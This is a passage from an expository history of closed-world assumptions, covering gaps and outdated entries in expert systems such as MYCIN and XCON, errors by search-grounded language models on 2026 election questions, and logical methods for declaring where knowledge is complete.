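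Both failures come from gaps in the knowledge base, but they would look very different to a doctor. Rejecting the name stops the consultation at the point where the program's knowledge ends. The cholera advice is a silent omission, in the terms of the volcano example, because no step fails and the doctor receives a normal-looking prescription that is correct as far as it goes.

The *Legionella* failure was visible only because the doctor already had a name to type. If the doctor had instead entered symptoms and a few test results to find a possible cause, MYCIN would have accepted every answer. It would then have gone through the organisms on its list and settled on one of them or none, without mentioning *Legionella*. Users get a clear warning of a gap in a fixed vocabulary when they already know what is missing, which is when they need the warning least.

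McCarthy thought the program did reasonably well as long as the user had common sense and understood its limitations. A physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. Specialists he consulted disagreed about whether doctors could safely be sold a copy. Some thought so, provided that someone kept it current. Others thought it was nowhere near usable because it couldn't detect when it had reached its limits, and McCarthy wondered whether this opinion came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that their users are idiots.

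In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of his lecture, McCarthy adds that MYCIN made no prognosis. Users could not ask it when a patient might go home or what harm penicillin might do. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of each treatment, but the rules recorded only which treatment to give.

### Dividing 100% among the diseases on a list

Many diagnostic programs calculated with probabilities instead of certainty factors, and there a closed list does its damage through simple arithmetic. The usual method, Bayes' rule, gives each disease a score: how common the disease is, multiplied by how likely the patient's findings would be if the patient had it. The program then divides each score by the total, so that the shares add up to 100%:

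share of disease *i* = *s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

Suppose three listed diseases score 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The total is 0.04, so the first disease gets 50%. Now suppose a fourth disease, which isn't on the list, would have scored 0.16. Including it raises the total to 0.20, so the first disease should get 10% and the fourth 80%.

If *u* is the chance that the patient has something unlisted, each reported share should be multiplied by 1 − *u*. Here that gives 50% × 0.2 = 10%. The program can't make this correction because it has no estimate of *u*, and its calculation sets *u* to zero.

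More evidence can increase the program's error. Suppose another test comes back positive, and that this happens in 20% of patients with the first disease, 2% of those with the second or third, and 90% of those with the unlisted one. The listed scores become 0.004, 0.0002 and 0.0002, so the program raises the probability of the first disease from 50% to 91%. Its correct probability, counting the unlisted disease, falls from 10% to under 3%. A doctor who rightly orders another test after an uncertain result would therefore see the program assign a higher probability to the wrong disease.

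A low total before the division may mean that nothing on the list fits, but the total can also be low when the patient has a listed disease. If each of twenty independent findings occurs in half the patients with a disease, fewer than one patient in a million with that disease will show all twenty, even though such a patient is typical. To interpret a low total, the program would need the score that an unlisted disease would have received.

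MYCIN was less prone to this error. Its certainty factors didn't have to add up to 1, so every organism could stay below 0.2, and the program could fail to identify anything. As the cryptococcus session shows, this was useful only if the program then reported the failure to the doctor.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

The best-known probabilistic program came from the surgeon Tim de Dombal's group in Leeds. For a patient with sudden abdominal pain, it divided the probability among seven diagnoses, including appendicitis, a perforated ulcer and pancreatitis. One of the seven was "non-specific abdominal pain", a category for pain that settles without any serious cause being found. The program could assign patients with none of the six named diseases to this category, but the diagnosis is reassuring, so it would be dangerous for a patient with a serious disease that the list left out.

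*Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (De Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) reports a test of the program on 304 patients. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. This suggests that a short closed list can work extremely well, as long as nearly all the patients have a condition on it.

Hospitals elsewhere that tried the program did not reproduce the Leeds accuracy, even when they adjusted for how common each disease was locally. Differences in how doctors in each place recorded the same signs are a likelier explanation than the program's list of seven diagnoses, which were hardly peculiar to Leeds. Doctors can disagree, for example, about whether an abdomen counts as "rigid". The program's probabilities came from Leeds patients examined by Leeds doctors, and it could not detect when signs were being recorded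 differently.

The program was still useful outside the hospital where it was developed. Adams, Chan and colleagues followed 16,737 patients at eight centres before and after the system was introduced (*Computer Aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain*, 1986). The accuracy of doctors' initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the rate of operations that found nothing wrong fell by almost half. The study compared two periods without randomising, so the effect of the computer's advice can't be separated from that of the standard forms and regular feedback that came with it.

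### How the programs scored

MYCIN's most careful test compared it with human prescribers. An earlier trial had been hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from a computer and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu and colleagues describe how, for the new test, a physician unacquainted with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. The set had to include at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

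| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases in which a treatable organism went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

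MYCIN came first, with 52 favourable ratings to the best specialist's 50. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers differed among themselves, but not that MYCIN beat the faculty. Scores were low all round partly because the judges often disagreed with one another. In one of its three failures, MYCIN prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis, as four of the eight judges had, but the other four rejected it because they wanted a second drug as well.

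The program also used drugs sparingly. The physicians who treated the real patients never missed an organism either, but they did it by prescribing two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

Within its field, MYCIN performed at least as well as specialists at a leading hospital. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to its being systematic. Doctors have to think of a rare disease to recognise it, whereas the program always checks for rare diseases "once information about them has been added to the knowledge base". This advantage comes from searching a fixed list exhaustively, which also means the program can't identify a disease that isn't on the list.

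The trial could hardly have revealed that weakness, because every patient had meningitis, one of the infections the program covered. The judges rated the choice of antimicrobial drugs, so they would not have marked down a prescription like the one for cholera, where the drug is right but something else is missing. Ten cases are also too few to measure how often rare failures occur. Yu and colleagues say that several hundred other test cases confirmed the program's competence, but they give no figures for them.

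INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered about 500 diseases across internal medicine. It ranked them by how well they explained the findings and accepted the leader once it was far enough ahead of its rivals. The rivals came from the same list, so a disease could win by a wide margin and still explain the findings poorly. In *INTERNIST-I, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the program on 19 notoriously hard cases published by the Massachusetts General Hospital, with 43 confirmed diagnoses in total.

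INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, compared with 28 for the hospital's own clinicians and 35 for the experts who discussed the cases in print. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. They reported that it couldn't reason about anatomy or the order of events in time, and that it sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong cause. Few of the defects they listed involved diseases missing from the program.

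*Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) comes closest to measuring how much accuracy a program loses when a disease is missing from its knowledge base. It tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-1, on 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The programs included the correct diagnosis in their output for 52% to 71% of all the cases, and for 71% to 89% of the 63 cases whose diagnosis was in all four knowledge bases.

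The gap between those two ranges, nearly twenty points, is a rough measure of closure. It is probably an overestimate, because diseases that all four teams had entered are likely to be better known and so perhaps easier to diagnose. Even in the 63 cases where the right answer was in the knowledge base, the programs missed it between 11% and 29% of the time, and extra coverage would not have prevented those errors.

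On average, the programs also suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that a panel of experts thought reasonable for a case. But each program proposed about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and later judged relevant. A program and a doctor working together could therefore cover more than either alone, which was always the intention. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs suited physicians who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. Whether doctors noticed missing diagnoses is a separate question about how far users rely on such advice.

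### Missing entries and shallow rules

These failures were all called brittleness, but they have two different causes, only one of which is closure. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask whether adding an entry would solve the problem. It would for *Legionella*. If the program had the name, the drugs that work and some rules linking the organism to symptoms, it would give a sensible answer for the next patient. An entry would also solve the problem with the stain that pointed to *Cryptococcus*.

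A program can also fail when its lists contain every relevant item. One MYCIN rule bars giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains growing teeth, but the rule doesn't include that reason. A doctor who knows it can decide to accept stained teeth if no other drug will save the child. A program that has only the rule can't weigh the staining against the child's life.

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey's study of MYCIN's rules, describes such associations as procedures distilled from underlying models of disease, and argues that only those models can justify them. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives an example in which A leads to A1, A1 to A2, and A2 to B. If nobody can observe the middle steps, the expert writes "if A, then B". This rule is all a doctor needs in ordinary practice, but it still fires when something stops A1 from leading to A2.

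Rules of this kind also don't show where they apply. Buchanan and Shortliffe point out that MYCIN stored definitions, causal laws and chance associations in the same form. As an example of a chance association, they suggest that *E. coli* might have infected proportionally more left-handed than right-handed people at one institution. A rule based on that association could improve results there but would mislead anywhere else, and nothing in the rule would distinguish it from the fact that every *E. coli* is a gram-negative rod. The Leeds program's loss of accuracy at other hospitals looks like a failure of this type, in which the program's list still fitted the patients but its numbers no longer did.

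MYCIN also lacked common sense. McCarthy once told it that a specimen of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and it accepted this. The program had recorded the patient's sex and the site of the specimen, and it even had a rule that male patients aren't pregnant, but it had no rule connecting the sex to the site.

The cholera error can be traced to either a missing rule or a missing causal model. Adding the rule "if cholera, replace fluids" would have corrected the advice without representing why fluids matter, and experts would still have had to think of a separate rule for every other infection that kills faster than the drug works. A program with a model of how fluid loss leads to death could have inferred the danger without such a rule. But unless its vocabulary also included a treatment for fluid loss, it would have predicted the death and still prescribed only tetracycline.

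The distinction between failures caused by shallow rules and those caused by missing entries matters for any comparison with language models. Only the missing entries are evidence that restricting a system to a fixed body of knowledge produces omissions, because shallow rules cause failures even when the knowledge is present. Of the evaluations described here, only that of Berner and colleagues separates the two.

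Buchanan and Shortliffe found that some missing entries were harder to repair than others. Overlapping rules could compensate for a missing test result and often for a missing rule. They could not compensate for a missing concept, because every rule that should have mentioned it was wrong in the same direction. Buchanan and Shortliffe admit that builders in this position were always tempted to add a few more parameters and rules before questioning the framework, and so would be slow to discover what it lacked.

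## Knowledge that was correct when it was entered

MYCIN did not include *Legionella* because the research on that bacterium came later. Its list of organisms was reasonable when it was written and became incomplete without anyone making a mistake. An entry that was true when an expert typed it in can also become false over time.

### Two effects of age

When an entry has become false, an expert system still finds it and gives a confident wrong "yes". If a new fact hasn't been entered, a closed system wrongly answers "no" or leaves the item off a list. Either way, the answer looks the same as those it gave when its knowledge was current. A rule that an expert gave a strength of 0.7, for example, keeps that strength for decades unless someone edits it.

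The table lists 40 of the 50 dangerous interactions among 1,000 drug pairs. If researchers discover ten more among pairs thought harmless, and nobody enters them, the system still answers "no" for 960 pairs, but 20 of those answers are now wrong instead of 10. A hospital that tracked only how often a "no" was right would see only a small drop, from 99% to 98%, while the share of dangerous interactions that the system missed rose from 20% to 33% (20 of 60).

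The damage is greater for pairs that someone already suspects of interacting. The table's recall has fallen from 80% to 67%, so for a pair with an even chance of interacting, the chance that a "no" is wrong rises from 17% to 25%. The ten pairs were dangerous all along, so the table was already this incomplete before anyone could have known. Other facts do change, such as a deadline that a legislature moves.

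Now suppose better trials show that four of the 40 listed pairs don't interact. The system still answers "yes" for all 40, and the four wrong answers keep some patients from getting a useful drug. Most old entries are still true, so deleting entries by age would cause new errors. Even if the 20 oldest entries include all four false ones, deleting those 20 also removes 16 real interactions, and a closed system will then answer "no" for all 16.

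Many changes make an existing entry false and also require a new one. When a legislature moves a deadline, for example, someone has to delete the old date and add the new one. If they only add the new date, the database holds two deadlines, which is not a contradiction unless another rule allows only one.

### Keeping up with Digital's catalogue

Digital Equipment Corporation learned how much work such repairs take when it adopted XCON, one of the first expert systems in daily industrial use. Digital sold its VAX-11 computers as collections of parts, and a customer's order might omit an essential part or combine incompatible ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand and could not keep up. John McDermott and several associates at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a rule-based program for the job, which they called R1 and Digital renamed XCON.

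The program took a purchase order and worked out what to add or substitute. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* that it then drew diagrams of how the parts, about 90 in a typical system, fitted together. Its knowledge consisted of rules for configuring a machine and separate descriptions of each component's properties. Digital's manufacturing organisation began using it regularly in January 1980.

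| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| First demonstration, April 1979 | about 250 |
| Delivery to Digital, 1980 | about 750 |
| End of 1980 | about 850 |
| 1982 | about 2,000 |
| November 1983 | about 3,300, plus 5,500 component descriptions |

The delivery figure comes from *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a Digital employee. The other figures come from kube-dojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a history that draws on Judith Bachant and McDermott's 1984 retrospective in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 5 No. 3).

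Some of this growth came from covering more computer models rather than from repairs. The first version configured only the VAX-11/780, and by November 1983 the program could handle every system that Digital sold in significant volume. The totals also leave out changes to existing rules, since a rewritten rule still counts as one rule.

Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that one "that is not updated will quickly become obsolete". Digital had assigned the job to a group made up mostly of engineers with no expertise in AI, and none of them knew the language McDermott's team had used to write the program. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. Digital later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

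According to kube-dojo, missing or incorrect rules could become rare after tens of thousands of orders, but missing component descriptions and product changes kept causing problems. This makes sense because a rule about filling a cabinet can outlast any particular disk drive, while every new drive needs its own description.

XCON had no information about a new component until someone described it to the program, even if Digital was already selling it. Digital itself decided which components existed, which should have made XCON one of the safest closed worlds, along with the airline's list of its own flights. Even an institution's record of its own actions is complete only if the people who maintain it keep up with those actions.

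What a user could see when a component was absent would have depended on whether the order named it. If a customer ordered a drive that had no description, its name was on the order, and anyone who compared the order with the diagrams could find the gap. If the missing part was a cable that the program should have added itself, the order and the diagrams would agree, and a technician would discover the problem while building the machine. If the missing part was merely a better alternative to an older one, the machine would work and probably nobody would ever find out. (These cases follow from the program's design and are not reported incidents.)

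XCON had better protection against unnoticed gaps than most medical programs, because technicians had to build what it specified. Before it went into production, six experts also examined its output for 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. The developers then corrected the rules and ran the orders again. Some former technical editors later became "mentors", who reviewed configurations and reported missing knowledge.

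By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, according to the university lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. If that rate held throughout, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders contained errors. The page adds that the system later needed expensive rewriting. Digital's staff were also worried about its size. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) cites a 1987 paper on "coping with the problems of a very large rulebase".

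### Old pages in a search index

A retrieval-grounded model also depends on maintenance, though the people who do it rarely know about the model. Its search system uses an index of documents as they were when the system last collected them. If a rule changes after that date, the search returns the old text. The model may then report that text accurately and still be wrong about the current rule.

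A real document supports such an answer, so restricting a model to retrieved documents does not prevent this kind of error. A reader who follows the citation will find the same outdated statement.

Updating the index adds new documents but often leaves old ones in place. Digital's maintainers could overwrite a component description when they corrected it, but a government that publishes a new deadline can't change the news articles, voter guides and archived PDFs that give the old one. A search may return several versions, and the model has to choose between them.

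A model's training data also ends at some date, so whether the model should trust a retrieved page over its memory depends on the page's date. It should trust a page newer than its training data, but if the page is older, the model may have learned a more recent fact in training. In that case, an instruction to always answer from the documents leads the model to give the outdated fact. If the page has no date, the model has little evidence about which source is more current.

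Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured in *HoH* how much harm an outdated passage does. They compared successive monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, picked out sentences in which a fact had changed, and had a language model write a question for each, with the current and outdated answers. They produced 96,124 questions and used 10,000 for testing. The prompt gave the models the current date and the date each document was last modified, and told them to prefer the most recent information.

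In one experiment, every model received a passage containing the current answer. The table below compares two sets of three passages. The other two passages were irrelevant in one set, while the second set included the outdated version as one of those two.

| Model | Right, without the outdated passage | Right, with it | Wrong, without it | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 14% |
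| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

The remaining answers were expressions of uncertainty, which also became more common. Irrelevant passages did little harm by comparison. Raising their number from two to six changed the largest model's share of wrong answers by less than half a percentage point.

The largest model gave wrong answers 9% of the time when the newest passage came first, compared with 20% when the oldest came first. Qwen did worse with the newest passage first, giving wrong answers 35% of the time, compared with 12% when it came last. Sorting documents by date could therefore reduce errors or greatly increase them, depending on the model.

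All three models often gave confident wrong answers when the search returned only the outdated version, but they were more willing to admit uncertainty when it returned neither version.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem in the search engine. With ordinary ranking, the top five results included the current document for 87% of questions and the outdated one for 88%. When they gave older documents a lower score, the figure for outdated documents fell to 50%, but the figure for current ones also fell, to 70%. Penalising age removes true evidence as well as false, which was also the hospital's problem with its 20 oldest entries.

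The three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's best, so current systems would probably make fewer errors. Every question also concerned a fact that had changed, which makes the test much harder than everyday use. The old and new passages were almost identical versions of the same article, while outdated material on the web comes from many different sources, and this difference may make the test either harder or easier than real use.

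### How to vote in 2026

Questions about American election rules test newer systems on facts that change often and matter to the people who ask. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states in June 2026. They asked in English and Spanish, with web search switched on, and compared the replies with answers they had compiled from official sources.

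Of the 900 answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete. Another 6% were outdated, presenting an earlier election's arrangements or a law that had recently changed as current, and 6% were wrong for other reasons. The remaining 16% were right on the main point but left out something a voter needed, so omissions were more common than outdated and otherwise wrong answers combined.

In Arizona, an outdated answer can lead to someone's ballot not being counted. If officials can't match the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has a few days to confirm it. The deadline was five business days after Election Day, but a bill temporarily changed it to five calendar days. For the election on Tuesday 3 November 2026, that moves the deadline from Tuesday the 10th to Sunday the 8th. Every model except Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline. Meta's Muse Spark also gave the date of the state's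 primary as 4 August, though Arizona had moved it to 21 July earlier in the year.

In Pennsylvania, a court had ruled in 2025 that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope could not by itself disqualify a mail ballot. All six models gave the opposite answer in at least one of the two languages. Several models' answers about Minnesota listed only registered Minnesota voters and notaries as eligible witnesses for an absentee ballot, although any adult US citizen has been eligible since 2024. Voters who believed this might give up for lack of a witness.

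Comparing the models helps to distinguish errors caused by bad evidence from errors in using it. In Arizona, no model gave accurate and complete answers more than 70% of the time, and the best and worst models were only 23 percentage points apart. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that up-to-date information was hard for all of the models to find. In Ohio the range was much wider, from 83% to 30%, which suggests that some models handled the available information far better than others.

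The researchers chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, so their figures overstate the national error rate. They also asked each question only once, and accessed five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack some of the public apps' safeguards.

A larger test in October, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

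National Public Radio reported the results the day before the election in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In one example, which Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) repeats, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive because part of the study used its developer interface. The nonprofit said its own comparison with the web version had found similar answers.

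The 13.9% includes both outdated answers and answers that were never true, so it doesn't show how many errors were due to age. The Michigan dates could have come from an old election calendar or from a plain mistake. The even split that de la Fuente and colleagues found may not apply here, because they tested different services on different questions.

### Whether live search solves the problem

A common reply is that a model with live web access doesn't have to rely on an old index or on its training, and there is evidence that searching helps. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, compared with 63% of all answers in the two languages. The models probably hadn't searched before giving the uncited answers, although they may also have skipped searching more often on particular kinds of question. DeepSeek's model treated the election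 cycle as 2025 in 36 responses, an error that could well come from its training.

But the Arizona and Pennsylvania errors occurred with search switched on. A live search gets the current version of each page it finds, but it can miss a newer bill or court ruling on another page, and an old page looks the same whether or not it has been superseded. Accuracy also didn't depend simply on citing official sources. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models.

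The formula for the drug table applies here too. If *p* is the chance that a rule has changed since the date of the page, and *r* is the chance that the search would return the change if there was one, then the chance that the page is out of date when no change turns up is *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*). In the HoH tests, the date-weighted search engine put the current document in its top five 70% of the time. With *r* at 70%, the remaining risk is under 2% for a rule with a 5% chance of having changed, and 23% for a rule with an even chance, as might be the case in a state that keeps rewriting its election law.

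A model can reduce that risk by running a second search for amendments and court cases. This works best when the model or the user already suspects what has changed. An example from Utah suggests how much the wording of a question matters, though it involves an omission rather than an outdated rule. Utah's mail ballots have a space for four identification digits, but officials can count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine explained the signature check.

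More searching raises *r* but can't bring it to 100%, because a search that finds no correction may have missed one. To rule out a newer correction, the model would need a source whose maintainer vouches that it includes every change up to a stated date.

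## Declaring which parts of a source are complete

A maintainer who vouches for a source provides information about what it covers, which more searching can't provide. When a search finds nothing, a program can then answer "no" where the source's records are complete and "unknown" elsewhere. Researchers have tried to provide this information in several ways since the early 1970s.

### What SCHOLAR inferred from its own gaps

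Carbonell and Collins report that early versions of the geography tutor SCHOLAR answered "no" when asked whether Brazil produced oil, only because the database had no entry for it. Later versions distinguished exhaustive lists from the rest. Few sets in geography are exhaustive, so it made sense to mark those and treat every other set as open.

In an example from Collins and colleagues, SCHOLAR's database listed Paraguay and Bolivia as Argentina's northern neighbours and marked the list as exhaustive, so SCHOLAR could deny that Uruguay was one of them. The list of Chilean cities was not marked as exhaustive, so São Paulo's absence from it did not show that São Paulo was outside Chile. SCHOLAR still rejected São Paulo as a Chilean city because the database placed it in Brazil.

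That answer depended on São Paulo having only one location. Whenever SCHOLAR found a single value, it treated that value as the only one. Collins and colleagues had seen people do the same. One person said that Philadelphia was not in New Jersey because it was in Pennsylvania. But there is another Philadelphia in Mississippi, and there may well be one in New Jersey too.

If SCHOLAR found no contradiction, it tried what its designers called a lack-of-knowledge inference. Every fact in the database had a numerical importance tag, from low numbers for the most important facts to higher numbers for finer details. To decide whether Guyana produced rubber, SCHOLAR searched for similar countries that did, and found Peru and Colombia. It then compared how detailed its entries on Guyana's agricultural products were with the level of detail at which rubber appeared for the other two. The more it had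 stored about Guyana's products, and the more important rubber was to Peru and Colombia, the stronger the inference that Guyana produced none.

Carbonell and Collins illustrate the calculation with oil in Uruguay. If oil has a tag of 3 for Venezuela, and the database describes Uruguay in enough detail to include facts with a tag of 8, Uruguay probably has no oil. But if the question is about sand, and no similar country has sand listed, SCHOLAR has no tag to compare and should answer "I don't know."

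In terms of the drug table, SCHOLAR roughly estimated recall for one question at a time. A detailed record of Uruguay probably includes any major product but may omit many minor ones, so a "no" is more reliable for major products.

SCHOLAR's designers took this inference from a human tutor's wrong answer. A student asked whether any part of South America other than Venezuela had oil. The tutor replied "Not particularly" and added that only Venezuela was making any money from it. Other countries were also making money from oil, though much less. The tutor knew the continent well enough to have heard of any other producer as large as Venezuela, but not of every small one. This kind of reasoning therefore justifies only "probably not", though a plain "no" would have been justified if the tutor had had an exhaustive list.

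### Keeping assumptions separate from facts

SCHOLAR could hedge its answers, but a program that passes conclusions from rule to rule must also track which ones are assumptions. Four hospital patients can illustrate three ways to do this. Ben's record lists a penicillin allergy. A note records that at least one of the twins, Carl and Dan, has the allergy, but doesn't identify which. Nobody has asked Ana. A program using Reiter's closed-world assumption would conclude that Ana has no allergy. It would also conclude that neither twin has one, which contradicts the note.

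**Default logic** treats the assumption as a rule of its own. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* describes a default as a conclusion that a system draws when it can't deduce certain information. The system has to attempt the deduction, not just look for an entry. For example, a travel program might assume that a customer lives in Palo Alto unless it can deduce otherwise. If it also has a rule that people live in the city where their employer is, it must try that rule before using the default.

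In the full theory, which Reiter published in 1980, the default for the ward would be:

patient(x) : ¬allergic(x) / ¬allergic(x)

This means that if x is a patient, and "x is not allergic" is consistent with everything else the program accepts, the program may conclude that x is not allergic. The default applies to Ana but not to Ben. If the program applies it to Carl, then Dan must be the allergic twin, so it can't apply to Dan. Starting with Dan gives the opposite result. The program therefore has two possible sets of conclusions, which Reiter called extensions, instead of a contradiction. A cautious program accepts only the conclusions found in both extensions. A program that picks one at random may recommend penicillin for the allergic twin.

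**Circumscription**, which McCarthy introduced in 1980, compares the possible situations that fit the facts and keeps those with as few allergies as possible. If A(P) stands for the facts about the set P of allergic patients, the definition is:

A(P) ∧ ¬∃p [A(p) ∧ p < P]

In words, the facts hold for P but not for any smaller set p contained in P. Two sets pass this test: {Ben, Carl} and {Ben, Dan}. Under circumscription, a conclusion follows if it is true in both cases, so Ana is not allergic and exactly one twin is. The note itself did not rule out both twins being allergic.

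Both methods still clear Ana for penicillin without evidence, but they make the assumption explicit, so someone can inspect and change it. If the default applied only to patients whom a nurse had asked about allergies, the program would draw no conclusion about Ana.

**Explicit negation** makes the difference visible in each condition. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz developed a form of logic programming around 1990 with two kinds of "not". In their system, "not allergic(Ana)" means that the program has failed to prove an allergy, while "¬allergic(Ana)" means that it has grounds to conclude that she has none. MYCIN's two negative conditions drew a similar distinction using certainty factors. A rule that prescribes penicillin can require the stronger form, and a separate rule can say when a failed search is good enough:

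¬allergic(x) if asked(x) and not allergic(x)

This is a local closed-world assumption, limited to the allergies of patients who have been asked about them. The program now treats Ana's allergy status as unknown. But if a nurse ticks the "asked" box without asking her, the program will conclude that she has no allergy.

### Looking for missing rules

These methods let an author declare where the knowledge is complete, but the author still has to know where that is. Suwa and colleagues built a checker for the chemotherapy adviser ONCOCIN that was meant to help by tabulating combinations of conditions and flagging any that had no rule.

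Their example concerns the dose of the drug Cytoxan in one treatment. The rules set the dose according to whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. Two combinations of these conditions had no rule, and both involved blood counts that called for a lower dose. For each gap, the checker could write out the conditions of a possible new rule in English and leave the dose for the expert to fill in.

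A default rule covered all four combinations with normal blood counts, so the checker flagged none of them and could not have detected a forgotten exception.

The checker also found rules that contradicted or duplicated each other, usually because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong drug or treatment. Some of the gaps it flagged needed no rule, such as those for a pregnant man or an alcoholic infant. An expert had to pick out these false alarms, but one of them led the team to realise that several yes-or-no items in the knowledge base should have been alternative values of a single item.

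The checker's tables used only the conditions and values that existing rules mentioned, so it couldn't find a condition that nobody had thought of, and it could miss important values. For example, the Cytoxan rules mentioned only cycle 1 by number, so the table had one row for "1" and another for "other". Cycles 2 and 6 shared a row even if the patient needed a different dose by cycle 6.

A later program, CHECK, applied similar tests to a wide variety of knowledge bases. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues report in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (1987) that it helped find gaps that both the expert and the engineer had overlooked.

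### The Softbot and its directory listings

For some sources, an agent can establish completeness by using a tool. In the 1990s, Keith Golden, Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld at the University of Washington worked on the Internet Softbot, a software agent that carried out requests by issuing Unix commands. Their 1994 paper, *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, describes the agent's planner, XII, which kept one database of facts about the world and another that recorded where those facts were complete.

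Suppose that the agent ran `ls -a`, which lists every file in a directory, on a directory called `/tex`. It stored the files it found in the first database and a note in the second that it now knew all the files in `/tex`. When it later needed to know whether some file was there, it took these steps:

1. If the first database had an entry for the statement, the agent used the recorded value, true or false.
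2. If there was no entry, it checked whether the second database declared that topic complete.
3. If so, the statement was false. Otherwise it was unknown, and the agent could run another command to find out.

The agent thus concluded from a single note that the directory held no other files, without storing a denial for every possible filename. The note didn't cover other directories. Its truth also depended on the exact command, because plain `ls` omits files whose names begin with a dot. If a programmer had described plain `ls` to the agent as a complete listing, the agent would have denied that those files existed.

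Actions could also cancel a completeness note. If the agent knew the length of every file in `/papers` and then compressed one, it didn't know the compressed file's length, so it lost the note covering all the lengths. Moving a new file into the directory also cancelled the note unless the agent measured the file. Moving a file out didn't, because the agent still knew the lengths of those that remained. Deleting every file in a directory gave the agent complete knowledge of the directory's contents, whatever it had known before.

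Golden and colleagues tested the agent on file searches and relocations, with and without this reasoning:

| Problems | Completeness notes | Plans examined | Steps executed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 solvable | Used | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| 22, of which 13 solvable | Not used | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14, all solvable | Used | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| 14, all solvable | Not used | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

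On the first set, the notes cut the number of steps by a factor of 13. The true reduction was probably larger, because without them the agent hit the 100-second limit on eight problems. On the second set, where every goal was achievable, the notes cut the number of steps by a factor of only 2.5. Completeness helps most when a goal is impossible, because an agent looking for a file that doesn't exist can stop only when it knows it has looked everywhere.

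*Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni and colleagues, 1997) reports that its method cut the number of actions the Softbot executed a hundredfold and took about two milliseconds per closed-world inference. The method missed fewer than 1% of the inferences the researchers wanted. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas) later gave a more general method that provably misses none.

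These experiments measured how much work the agent saved, but not how often its "no" was wrong. The planner assumed that its information was correct and that the world changed more slowly than it could plan and act. If another user saved a file in `/tex` just after the listing, the agent would keep reporting that the file did not exist. The full Softbot reduced this risk by setting expiry times on its beliefs, including its completeness notes.

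Planning researchers still use such declarations. In an example from Soutchanski (2026), a planner has the information that only boxes B4 and B5 can be inside truck T3. This rules out every other box but leaves open whether either of those two is there.

### Completeness statements for databases and graphs

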